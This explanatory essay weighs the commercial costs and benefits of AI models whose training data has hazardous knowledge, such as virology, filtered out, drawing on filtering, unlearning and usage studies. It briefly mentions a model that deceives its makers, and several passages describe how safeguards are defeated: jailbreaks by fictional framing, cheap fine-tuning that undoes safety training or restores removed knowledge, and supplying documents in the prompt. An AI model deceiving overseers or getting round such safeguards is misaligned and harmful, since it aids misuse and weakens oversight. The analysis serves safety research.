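# Commercial and competitive pressures against AI models that are deliberately kept ignorant

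## What is a knowledge-limited model, and why would anyone build one?

A knowledge-limited model is an AI language model whose developer has deliberately kept some body of knowledge out of it. The missing knowledge may be narrow, such as methods for making a virus more contagious, or it may include most of what general models know. The idea comes from AI safety research, and much of its difficulty comes from dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, the virology that helps a laboratory design a vaccine would also help someone trying to start an epidemic. The leading AI companies sell general assistants, and they compete with one another and with models that anyone can download for free. Even a well-engineered knowledge-limited model has to compete in that market.

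### How a language model acquires knowledge

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a passage of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set those numbers in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts its way through an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and its weights are adjusted slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. The model learns facts without anyone selecting them, because weights that encode some chemistry are better at predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook, and the same holds for tax law and soap opera plots. It can learn even from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

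In post-training, which comes next, the developer trains the network further on example conversations and human ratings until it behaves like an assistant. Further training of a finished model on a small set of data is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Fine-tuning mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a post on the research forum LessWrong, reviewed studies of what fine-tuning does inside a network and compared it to "learning a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms". The models in those studies were far weaker than current ones, but Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly describe pretraining as instilling capabilities more or less indiscriminately and post-training as bringing them out in usable form.

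### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can first limit a model's knowledge through pretraining data filtering, which means removing documents or passages on chosen subjects before the model learns from its main body of text. *Deep Ignorance* (EleutherAI, 2025) did this for biological hazards, using a list of about 6,000 telltale terms and a small classifier to sort more than 400 million documents. Rathi and Radford instead removed single words and word fragments, leaving the rest of each document in place.

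A developer who has already trained the model can try machine unlearning, which *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress specific types of knowledge". One technique, RMU, retrains the network so that its internal representation of the unwanted subject moves towards a random pattern while its representation of everything else stays the same. Unlearning often only suppresses the knowledge. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning restored it, and they attribute this to the way networks store what they learn. Knowledge of virology, for example, is not stored in one place from which an engineer could remove it.

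Developers more commonly leave the knowledge in the model and control its release. One method is to train the model to refuse some requests that it has the knowledge to answer. Another is to add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. Both can fail against a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the safeguard, such as a request for a story in which a character explains the forbidden procedure. A model with only these protections is not knowledge-limited, even if it seems cautious to users.

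### One question, two models

Suppose a user asks which changes to a certain animal virus would let it spread between people. A refusing model has the relevant virology in its weights but replies that it cannot help. A model that never learned the virology may give a vague or wrong answer. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from small experimental models as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. One of their models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then got stuck repeating the word "bacteria". Another answered a question about dry lips fluently, but suggested cancer or heart disease. The largest of these models had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and a bigger model's wrong answers might well be more convincing.

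Such nonsense would make a poor product, but a developer can also teach an ignorant model to decline. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions. The models whose training data had individual medical words removed then refused new health questions at twice the rate of an ordinary model, without refusing noticeably more everyday questions. Rathi and Radford attribute this to the model needing only to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. Removing whole documents worked less well, because that model refused everyday questions almost as often as medical ones. A customer could therefore receive the same polite refusal from a model that knows the answer and from one that does not.

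A successful jailbreak of a model that refuses virology questions yields accurate answers, whereas a knowledge-limited model still gives inaccurate ones when jailbroken. However, limiting a model's knowledge affects only what is in its weights. When EleutherAI put the abstract of a relevant paper into the prompt, its filtered models answered questions about the paper nearly as well as an unfiltered one. A knowledge-limited model with a web search tool may therefore be much less limited than its maker intended.

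How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can screen every request, repair a refusal that stops working and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which the developer cannot recall. Whoever downloads it can leave out the safety classifier. The model itself is still trained to refuse, but that training is easy to remove. The work that scasper reviewed includes a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training, and others in which harmless data had the same effect. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, because the attacker has to find the material and pay for the training. The durability of a removal is the amount of data, computing and money needed to restore what the developer took out,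 and it is always finite. EleutherAI hopes only that filtering will hold against people who lack good data, and does not expect it to withstand unlimited retraining.

### From one hazardous slice to a single subject

Proposals differ widely in how much knowledge they would remove. The narrowest remove one hazardous area from a general assistant, as EleutherAI tried to do. scasper calls this a blacklist, since the developer names what the model must not know. A whitelist admits only what the intended job requires. scasper leans towards whitelists for high-stakes uses but denies that this is a plea for very narrow AI, since many useful systems need wide abilities. One of the post's examples is an image generator, which does not need to be good at making fake pornography of real people.

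The argument for restricting a model's knowledge broadly is that a strict whitelist can exclude abilities that nobody foresaw would cause trouble, while a blacklist protects only against dangers that somebody thought to list. A whitelist doesn't guarantee safety, because many abilities are dual-use and, scasper thinks, a model can probably learn to do harmful things even from material that looks harmless. Models trained on tightly curated text also "simply might not be smart enough" for many of the jobs people want done.

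Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a fairly extreme version called "STEM AI". The model would learn purely from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers would use tools for inspecting the network's internals to check that it was not modelling anything else. The aim is to keep the model ignorant of people, because a system with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick anyone. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not think the restriction was sufficient by itself, since a model confined to science could still build another model without that limit.

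Hubinger divided the commercial problem into training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the procedure without losing that lead, and performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system would fill the economic niches for which people want advanced AI. He left the training question open because the answer depends on how hard scientific problems prove for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He called performance "perhaps one of the biggest sticking points", because confining the system to science could drastically limit its uses. Yet he also thought that protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger gains than any other form of advanced AI, and a buyer who wanted those gains would then lose little from the restriction. Such a model could suit a drug company or a government laboratory, but it would be a much poorer fit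 for a firm that sells one assistant to lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren. Hubinger also noted a non-commercial drawback, which is that a model that cannot think about people cannot help make later AI systems safe for them.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, only partly supports narrow models. It proposes "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many task-focused systems, including some that develop new systems, together provide everything people might want from a single all-purpose agent. Its list of ways to constrain these systems includes "knowledge metering", which limits the information a system receives, and focused curricula for training specialists. Drexler was fairly optimistic about competition, arguing that because buyers pay for services, economic and military rivalry do not in themselves require a general, self-directed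 agent. To the criticism that many differentiated systems would be expensive to develop, he replied that engineers already build complex products by combining specialised parts. He still expected somebody to build the general agent "unless actively prevented", because so many people dream of doing it.

Drexler is optimistic about narrow tasks, but his argument comes close to supporting the case against narrow knowledge. His example is machine translation, a narrow task that systems do better the more they know about sport, chemistry and human motives. He predicted "strong incentives to incorporate broader and deeper world knowledge" as translation improved. He also expected developers to divide expertise among components in whatever way worked best, without trying to restrict any of them, so a company could follow his plan fully without removing any knowledge from its models.

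Two papers make a more straightforwardly commercial case for specialists. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes language models devoted to one domain and points to AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, and GraphCast, which forecasts weather. Its central proposition is that a specialist will do better than a generalist of the same capacity inside its domain and worse outside it. The paper acknowledges that this rests on simplifying assumptions, including that domains are independent of one another, which Drexler's translation example calls into question. The comparison also holds capacity fixed, whereas a large developer can build a bigger model. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that buyers will neglect systems that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the domains that matter to them. It also observes that some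 apparently general models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. This favours generalists, since they can have the benefits of specialisation without giving up any knowledge. AlphaFold and GraphCast are also limited as commercial examples, because their makers never had to turn away customers who wanted help with unrelated subjects.

### Two reasons to want ignorance

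Most current work aims to prevent misuse by people. The worry is that a model could give someone with bad intentions expertise they would otherwise lack, especially in biology, and that refusals and classifiers won't stop every attempt to extract it. If the model lacks the knowledge, it can't provide it even when those safeguards fail. This motive favors removing knowledge narrowly, because a developer can ask specialists which parts of a field are dangerous and try to keep the rest. But the line is hard to draw when the same knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses, and a capable attacker who has the right papers can give them to the model.

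The other motive is to prevent unwanted behaviour by the model itself. Hubinger worried about a system that pursues aims at odds with its makers' and knows enough about people to deceive them, and scasper hopes that a model with fewer unneeded abilities would go wrong in fewer unforeseen ways. Acting on this motive would mean withholding much broader and more ordinary knowledge than preventing misuse does. Understanding what people want, believe and overlook is a large part of what makes an assistant worth paying for. It may also help with safety, since Drexler wanted AI systems to read widely about human life so that they could predict which actions people would approve of. Filtering also appears to work better for removing subjects than for removing habits. Earlier studies that Rathi and Radford discuss found that models which had seen fewer examples of toxic text were worse at recognising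 it, probably because toxic remarks are everyday words combined in a nasty way, whereas a model trained without a science has hardly met that science's vocabulary. For now, the case for filtering to prevent misuse is better supported, and acting on it would require a company to give up less.

### Who gains and who pays

To remove even a narrow area of knowledge, a developer has to build and run a filter, accept some damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and disappoint customers with legitimate questions. EleutherAI assumes that developers will not adopt filtering widely unless its effect on unrelated knowledge is minimal. The benefit is preventing a disaster, which mostly helps people who never bought the product.

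The problem resembles pollution, because a developer may pay for only part of the harm done with its product. Let $H$ be the expected harm that a removal prevents, $c$ its full cost to the developer, including lost sales, and $s$ the internalised share, the fraction of the harm that the developer pays for. If $c$ captures all the costs, the public gains whenever $H > c$, but a developer that considers only its own finances will act when $sH > c$. In an invented example, a removal costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm. The public would gain from it, but a company that would pay for 5 per cent of the harm has a financial reason to spend at most $5 million on it. Competition can raise $c$ further through defection, in which one company sells an unrestricted product and takes customers from a competitor that restricts its own.

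Removal also competes with the developer's other safeguards. A company can lift a refusal for a hospital or a vaccine laboratory by changing a setting. This lets it offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the general public doesn't get. Knowledge that never entered the weights is harder to sell because the company must train it back in, keep a second model, or supply the documents separately.

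## What does removing knowledge cost a developer, and what does it buy?

Filtering training data takes little computing. EleutherAI calculated that filtering out biological hazards added at most 0.83 per cent to the computing needed to train a model, and the job took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The developer loses more when the filter removes useful knowledge along with the hazardous kind. The benefit depends on how much of the hazardous knowledge the model actually fails to learn, and on how easily somebody can put it back.

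### Inside a filtering pipeline

EleutherAI built a blocklist from scientific papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological threats. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, went through 15,231 papers and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then checked each term again in isolation, and the team kept only those that appeared often enough in the threat-related papers compared with general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. A random sample includes "filoviruses", the family to which Ebola belongs, but also the everyday medical terms "memory b cells", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "microcephaly".

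A simple text search then checked the corpus for terms on the blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 per cent of the main training set, passed without further checks. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the threat-related documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were threat-related. A developer can delete everything the blocklist flags, which EleutherAI calls the strong filter, or use a classifier to check the flagged documents.

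EleutherAI's classifier was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to score new ones between 0 and 1. The pipeline removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed about 2 per cent of documents from the last, more scientific stage of training. EleutherAI preferred 0.0105, which removed even slightly suspect documents, about 5 per cent of the total. There is no technically correct threshold, because a lower one catches more of the hazardous text but also removes more ordinary science. What EleutherAI calls the weak filter used only the blocklist on the main training text and used the classifier only in the last stage.

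After removing the flagged documents, the developer has to replace them, or the model will train on less science overall. EleutherAI added documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which is probably one reason its filtered models still did well on other subjects.

The team also looked at a small random sample of the text the weak filter removed. Some of it no customer would miss, including a report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about hiding the source code of Windows software. But the sample also included a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, a summary of research on lung transplant rejection, and an answer about modifying amoxicillin to work against resistant bacteria. A drug company's staff might well ask about any of these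 subjects.

About 70 per cent of the extra computing went on preparing the classifier, mostly because larger models had to write and label examples for it. A developer only has to do this once, however big its corpus, so the percentage should be smaller for a commercial training run.

### What the filtered models failed to learn

EleutherAI trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for the filtering, on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments) each. It tested them with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full test, so the team dropped every question that three other models could all answer from the choices alone. On the remaining questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the unfiltered model scored 43.0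 per cent and the weakly filtered one 34.0. In a harder format, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, the scores were 36.3 and 26.8 per cent, so the filtered model did barely better than chance.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average score on four standard tests rose from 56.1 to 57.9 per cent with the weak filter and fell to 55.5 per cent with the strong one. These figures may understate the commercial loss, though. The team left virology and medical genomics out of its check on harmless biology because they overlap too much with the hazard test, and those are the fields where paying customers would notice the loss. One WMDP-Bio question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Anyone working on gene therapy would need a model to know this, but in the experiment a wrong answer counts as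 a success. The models were also weak to begin with. The unfiltered one scored 45 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and testing a model that knows little advanced biology can't show how much of that knowledge a filter would remove.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports a smaller effect from removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team compared six ways of recognising such text. Giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of written rules worked best on labelled examples, but running it over the whole corpus would have been too expensive. When the team used it only to double-check what a cheaper classifier had flagged, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that their test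 documents, which an AI had written, did not resemble real training text. If so, a developer can't judge a filter by its score on labelled examples and has to train a model to find out whether the filter works.

With the cheaper classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons-related questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. That is 2.9 points, or about 9 per cent of the original score, yet Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33 per cent reduction. Their reason is that a model with no relevant knowledge would still get 25 per cent by guessing, so they count only the part of the score above chance:

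$$\frac{\text{filtered} - \text{chance}}{\text{unfiltered} - \text{chance}} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

One third of the measurable knowledge was lost. The method is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the test used. The same formula, applied to EleutherAI's scores for the weak filter, gives a reduction of 50 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and 84 per cent in the harder format, for the same two models.

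The breadth of the filter probably explains much of the remaining gap. EleutherAI deliberately over-filtered, and its blocklist removed more than 8 per cent of the main training documents. Anthropic targeted text that was itself harmful, and chose a threshold at which it saw no significant damage elsewhere. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most.

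A more precise filter reduces this conflict but doesn't end it. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from their models using a classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to biology or to computer security. They trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. Their largest models still lost a little knowledge of biology, but nothing measurable in less related subjects.

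Rathi and Radford's headline result is a "compute slowdown" of 7,000 times, meaning that their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 times. The ratios look more dramatic than exam scores because a model's predictions improve very slowly as computing grows, so a modest gap in skill corresponds to an enormous gap in computing. Both ratios rose with model size, which is encouraging for commercial developers, whose models are far bigger than any in the study. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses.

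The same trend appears in models that are not trained on human language. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering was easier than it was for EleutherAI in one respect, because the protein database records which organism each sequence comes from, so there was no need to guess from vocabulary what to remove. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the database, and performance on other proteins barely changed. Scaling from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of viral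 mutations only 36 per cent as much when viral proteins were left out of training as when they were included, but it improved performance on other proteins 99 per cent as much.

However, the damage was very uneven. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about three quarters of the lost skill at predicting viral sequences, probably because the unfiltered model had been best at predicting retroviruses. Predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza hardly got worse. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had removed every viral protein from its training data and still have done little to reduce its model's knowledge of influenza.

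### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

EleutherAI attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 threat-related papers, for 10,000 updates and about 305 million tokens. It reports that by the end the filtered models had improved but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. The team also tested circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a network's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. A model protected this way reached the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of the same training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid this protection, but had no effect on what the filtered models knew. So a customer who adapts a filtered open-weight model to its own documents will not restore the missing subject by accident.

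Co-author Stephen Casper overstated these results when the University of Oxford (2025) announced them, saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper acknowledges that 10,000 updates is not very many in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues later reported that one such run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip, which costs roughly $50.

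Their own protein models were no more robust. Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored the largest one to the unfiltered level using 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). At $4 an hour for an H100 chip, that costs $47 to $79. The recovered models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on viral ones.

EleutherAI calls filtering tamper-resistant and Maiwald and colleagues call it not durable, but they are describing attacks that took nearly the same amount of compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, EleutherAI's attack took about 13 exaFLOPs, just below the range that restored the largest protein model. EleutherAI was comparing filtering with safeguards that fail within a few hundred updates, while Maiwald and colleagues were considering what an attacker can afford.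 The only real difference in outcome was that the protein model recovered completely and the language models had not yet done so.

If computing is this cheap, the attacker's main expense has to be the data. Maiwald and colleagues left it out of their estimate, reasoning that most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. For text, EleutherAI thinks good data may be the main bottleneck, noting that the WMDP team reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because the money also paid for exam questions and the papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. An attacker could also collect dangerous documents using the same kind of classifier that developers use to find and delete them. Hazardous material may be much harder to assemble than the PubMed papers that stood in for it, but nobody has established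 how much of it an attacker would need.

Filtering may not remove all of the knowledge. Researchers from the AI data company Scale, Princeton University and elsewhere studied open-weight biological models, such as the DNA model Evo 2, whose developers had filtered out data on dangerous pathogens. The researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist in the models' hidden layers, from which common techniques can recover it.

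Developers can make filtered knowledge harder for an attacker to restore by also training the model to predict text on that subject worse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of their training text, then followed every 50 ordinary updates with one reversed update on some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of PubMed papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, models needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with the new method, about 20 times as many. In the smallest models they tried, the new method required only three times as many tokens as filtering alone. It reduced performance on biology somewhat more than document filtering alone, but less than token filtering.

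Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the absolute amounts are small, despite the twentyfold improvement. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, 2.09 million tokens on a model of that size would cost a few cents. Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens in this experiment, whereas EleutherAI's models had not fully recovered after 305 million. EleutherAI's models were larger, but the tests also differed. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while EleutherAI's exam tests knowledge of particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi also continued their attack well past the official point of recovery, and at the end the two largest models trained with their method were still worse at medical question-answering than models with filtering alone. A model's durability therefore depends on what the attacker has to achieve, and a developer who quotes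 a figure for it should say what that was.

### What search and supplied documents give back

The most serious limit on the benefit of removing knowledge is that this fine-tuning is unnecessary if the user supplies the missing text or the model finds it on the web.

There are still reasons not to dismiss filtering. EleutherAI's filtered models did well when given an abstract in the prompt, but the test used 1,000 questions that EleutherAI built and that a non-expert with the same abstract would find trivial. It shows that a filtered model can understand a text it is given, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model could plan a laboratory procedure from many papers or recognize that one of them is wrong. EleutherAI also argues that a model adds little when the information is that easy to find, since the person could have searched for it unaided. This holds for looking up a fact,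 but it is less convincing for a very capable model that reads hundreds of papers in an afternoon and explains them to someone who could not have followed one.

Extra safeguards can partly close this gap. When EleutherAI added circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model failed the questions even when given the answer. An attacker with the weights could still defeat the safeguards by fine-tuning the model and supplying it with documents, and no defence the team tried withstood the combination. A company that keeps its weights private can also block certain search results. Rathi and Radford expect ignorance to make the company's safety classifier more effective, because a model that has to work through an unfamiliar subject step by step gives the classifier more to detect. But the company is then relying on screening that removing the knowledge might have made unnecessary. Anthropic has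 decided against relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons.

Removing knowledge therefore protects most when the developer publishes the weights or fears their theft, and the likely misuser has little data and little skill. It adds least to a hosted assistant that has good classifiers and a search tool, and the leading companies earn much of their money from that product.

### When removal pays

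The rule in the introduction becomes more useful once the cost of removal is split into lost sales and the filtering itself. Removal then pays when

$$\theta \cdot \Delta H > s \cdot d \cdot R + F$$

Here $\theta$ is the internalised share of harm (called $s$ in the introduction, but $s$ has a different meaning here) and $\Delta H$ is the fall in expected harm from the removal. On the cost side, $R$ is the developer's revenue, $s$ is the share of revenue from uses the removal impairs, $d$ is the fraction of that share the developer loses, and $F$ is the cost of filtering. All amounts must cover the same period, such as one year.

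Take an invented company with revenue of $10 billion. Suppose that 2 per cent of it comes from work that needs the removed subject, that half of this business leaves, and that filtering costs $20 million. The right-hand side is then

$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times \$10{,}000\text{m} + \$20\text{m} = \$100\text{m} + \$20\text{m} = \$120\text{m}$$

If the company expected to pay for all the harm done with its product, it would gain from removing knowledge whenever that prevented more than $120 million of harm. If it expected to pay for 5 per cent of the harm, the removal would have to prevent more than $2.4 billion, and at 1 per cent, more than $12 billion.

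Filtering makes up only a sixth of the total, even though $20 million is not a low estimate for it. If training cost $1 billion, EleutherAI's 0.83 per cent would come to about $8 million, leaving $12 million for staff and trial runs. The filter's precision affects the total more than its price does. A filter that drove away a tenth of the affected business instead of half would reduce the total to $40 million, even at the same price. A broad removal that affected 10 per cent of revenue, with half of that leaving, would raise it to $520 million. A company could also lower $d$ by keeping the knowledge in a removable part of the network, which it would leave in place for vetted customers.

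Search tools and fine-tuning affect the calculation through $\Delta H$. Suppose that $5 billion of expected harm remains despite refusals and classifiers, and that removal would prevent all of it. A company that pays for 5 per cent of the harm would save $250 million, more than the $120 million that removal costs. Now suppose that the filter and the cost to honest customers stay the same, but misusers get around the removal in 60 per cent of cases by supplying documents or retraining the model. Removal then prevents only $2 billion of harm and saves the company $100 million, which is less than it costs.

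The rule is rough. It overstates the cost by counting all lost revenue as lost profit, when a company that loses a customer also stops paying for the computing that served it. The bigger problem is that none of the five experiments measured $s$ or $d$. A company can't work out how many biologists will cancel from a two-point drop on a biology exam. Customers also may not buy one subject at a time. If a hospital group uses the same assistant in its virology laboratory and its billing office, and moves both to a rival when the laboratory complains, then $s$ has to include the billing office.

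## Do buyers want a model that knows something about everything?

No leading AI company publishes how much of its revenue depends on a given subject. Several do publish data on what people ask their assistants, which allows a rough estimate of how much usage would be affected by removing a subject from a model's knowledge. Usage data can't establish whether the affected customers would leave.

### What people use assistants for

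One of the largest studies is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They sampled more than a million messages from consumer accounts, had a language model sort them by topic, and compared the model's labels with human judgments on a separate set of chats. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, made up 28.3 per cent of messages, writing 28.1 per cent, seeking information 21.3 per cent and computer programming only 4.2 per cent.

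OpenAI now repeats this analysis on a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined the data for September 2026 and found that practical guidance was still the largest category, at 28.1 per cent, while writing had fallen to 21.4 per cent. According to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, about one message in five seeks information. Images and other media rose from 2.0 per cent in July 2024 to 8.8 per cent, while programming, mathematics and data analysis together fell from 13.5 to 4.6 per cent. These changes matter to any developer thinking of building a model from a list of permitted subjects, because one who drew up the list from the mid-2024 figures would have planned for a lot of writing and code and almost no images.

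OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out some of the best customers, because it covers only accounts that individuals manage and excludes company subscriptions and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use.

The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covers one week of Claude use in February. Coding was the top application at 35 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Use of Claude's own website was becoming more varied, with the ten most common tasks accounting for 19 per cent of traffic, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) draws on conversations sampled continuously and classified by what the user took away. Explanations were the most common at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per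 cent. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slide decks to medical questions, emotional support and investment advice.

### How much of this a removal would touch

None of these studies has a category for biology, let alone virology. Health is the nearest substitute, and the best figures on it come from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by 65,689 adults on an American panel. A language model classified each conversation under one of 28 main subjects, based on the person's side of it. Health and medicine was the largest, at 10.2 per cent.

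That figure could be too low or too high. When Rutgers University used a classifier that looked for any health content, the share rose to 22 per cent, or nearly 18 per cent without emotional support. Pupils revising for biology exams would add a little more, since tutoring and teaching made up about a tenth of messages in the 2025 ChatGPT study. But many health conversations need no biology. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, including comparisons of plans and help with claims. The share also depends on the unit, because The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* counts single messages and gives about half of Rutgers's main figure. A model with no biology would probably do worse in between 5 and 20 per cent of consumer conversations.

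Restricting a model to one domain would affect far more conversations. A model that knew only programming and mathematics would be useless for about 95 per cent of ChatGPT's consumer messages and roughly 65 per cent of use on Claude, where coding is much more common. Even a model confined to health, the largest subject in the Rutgers data, would be useless in nine conversations out of ten.

There is only indirect evidence of how often people ask about hazardous virology. Some comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model that has the knowledge but blocks some biology requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut those blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 but kept barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the remaining blocks all fell on the subjects still barred, those subjects made up about 15 per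 cent of what the old safeguards had caught. Applying that share to Rutgers's 10.2 per cent gives about 1.5 per cent of conversations. The true share should be far lower, because the old safeguards had picked out the biology requests that looked most dangerous, and few everyday health questions are of that kind.

At the other end, few workers need to know how to enhance a pathogen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 20,000 microbiologists in a workforce of about 155 million, or one worker in nearly 8,000, and most of them don't need that knowledge. Students, doctors and curious readers would add to the demand. A reasonable guess is that removing only that knowledge would affect between one conversation in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A real filter would affect more, because it would also remove material outside its target, as EleutherAI's did when its blocklist caught everyday terms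 from immunology.

A subject can matter to many customers even if it makes up a small share of conversations. Health was the main subject of one conversation in ten, but 49 per cent of the Rutgers panel had at least one conversation in which it was the main or a secondary subject. For politics, government and law, the figures were 7.8 per cent of conversations and 47 per cent of people. A company that removed all biology from its model would therefore disappoint around half its customers at some point in the year.

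Hazardous virology can't come up for that many users. If it came up in one conversation in 10,000, the whole Rutgers panel would have had about 340 such conversations, so at most 340 people, or 0.5 per cent, could have had one. If it came up in one in 1,000, the maximum would be about 5 per cent. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so even 0.5 per cent could mean 5 million people, though most of them would notice the gap in the model's knowledge only once or twice.

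These are shares of use, but a company cares about shares of revenue. A free user who asks about a virus once a year brings in almost no revenue, while one drug company may pay for thousands of seats. The 2 per cent of revenue at risk in the earlier break-even example looks high for a consumer assistant but could be too low for a developer that sells heavily to the life sciences.

### Why one product covering everything earns more

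Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson's *Bundling Information Goods* (1999) explains why a seller of many information goods, such as articles or software, might do better with one price for the whole collection than with a price for each item. Extra copies cost almost nothing to make, so the seller loses little by including items that a given buyer will never open. The seller gains because it is easier to predict what a buyer will pay for a large collection than for one article, since high and low valuations of individual items tend to cancel out.

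Suppose that each of 20 topics is worth somewhere between nothing and $1 to a buyer, with every value equally likely and each topic independent of the others. A seller with a separate price for each topic does best at 50 cents. Half of the buyers pay, which brings in 25 cents per topic and $5 per buyer in all. The 20 topics together are worth $10 to the average buyer, and the spread around that average is small:

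$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{20 \times \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx \$1.29$$

About 94 per cent of buyers would pay $8 for the collection, which brings in about $7.50 per buyer, 50 per cent more than selling the topics separately. The advantage grows with the number of topics, because the collection's average value to buyers rises in proportion to that number, while the spread in what they would pay rises only with its square root.

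A smaller invented case shows what happens when the seller takes a topic away. Three organisations would pay these amounts per user per month for an assistant that knows each subject:

| Buyer | Law | Biology | Programming | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | $20 | $4 | $6 | $30 |
| Vaccine laboratory | $5 | $20 | $5 | $30 |
| Software company | $7 | $3 | $20 | $30 |

If the seller offers each subject separately, it earns the most by charging $20 for each. Only the buyer who badly needs a subject will pay that, so the seller takes in $60. If it sells one assistant that covers everything, all three buyers pay $30 and it takes in $90. The extra $30 comes from the buyers' side interests, such as the law firm's occasional programming question. To earn money from those interests with separate products, the seller would have to lower each product's price and earn less from its main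 customer.

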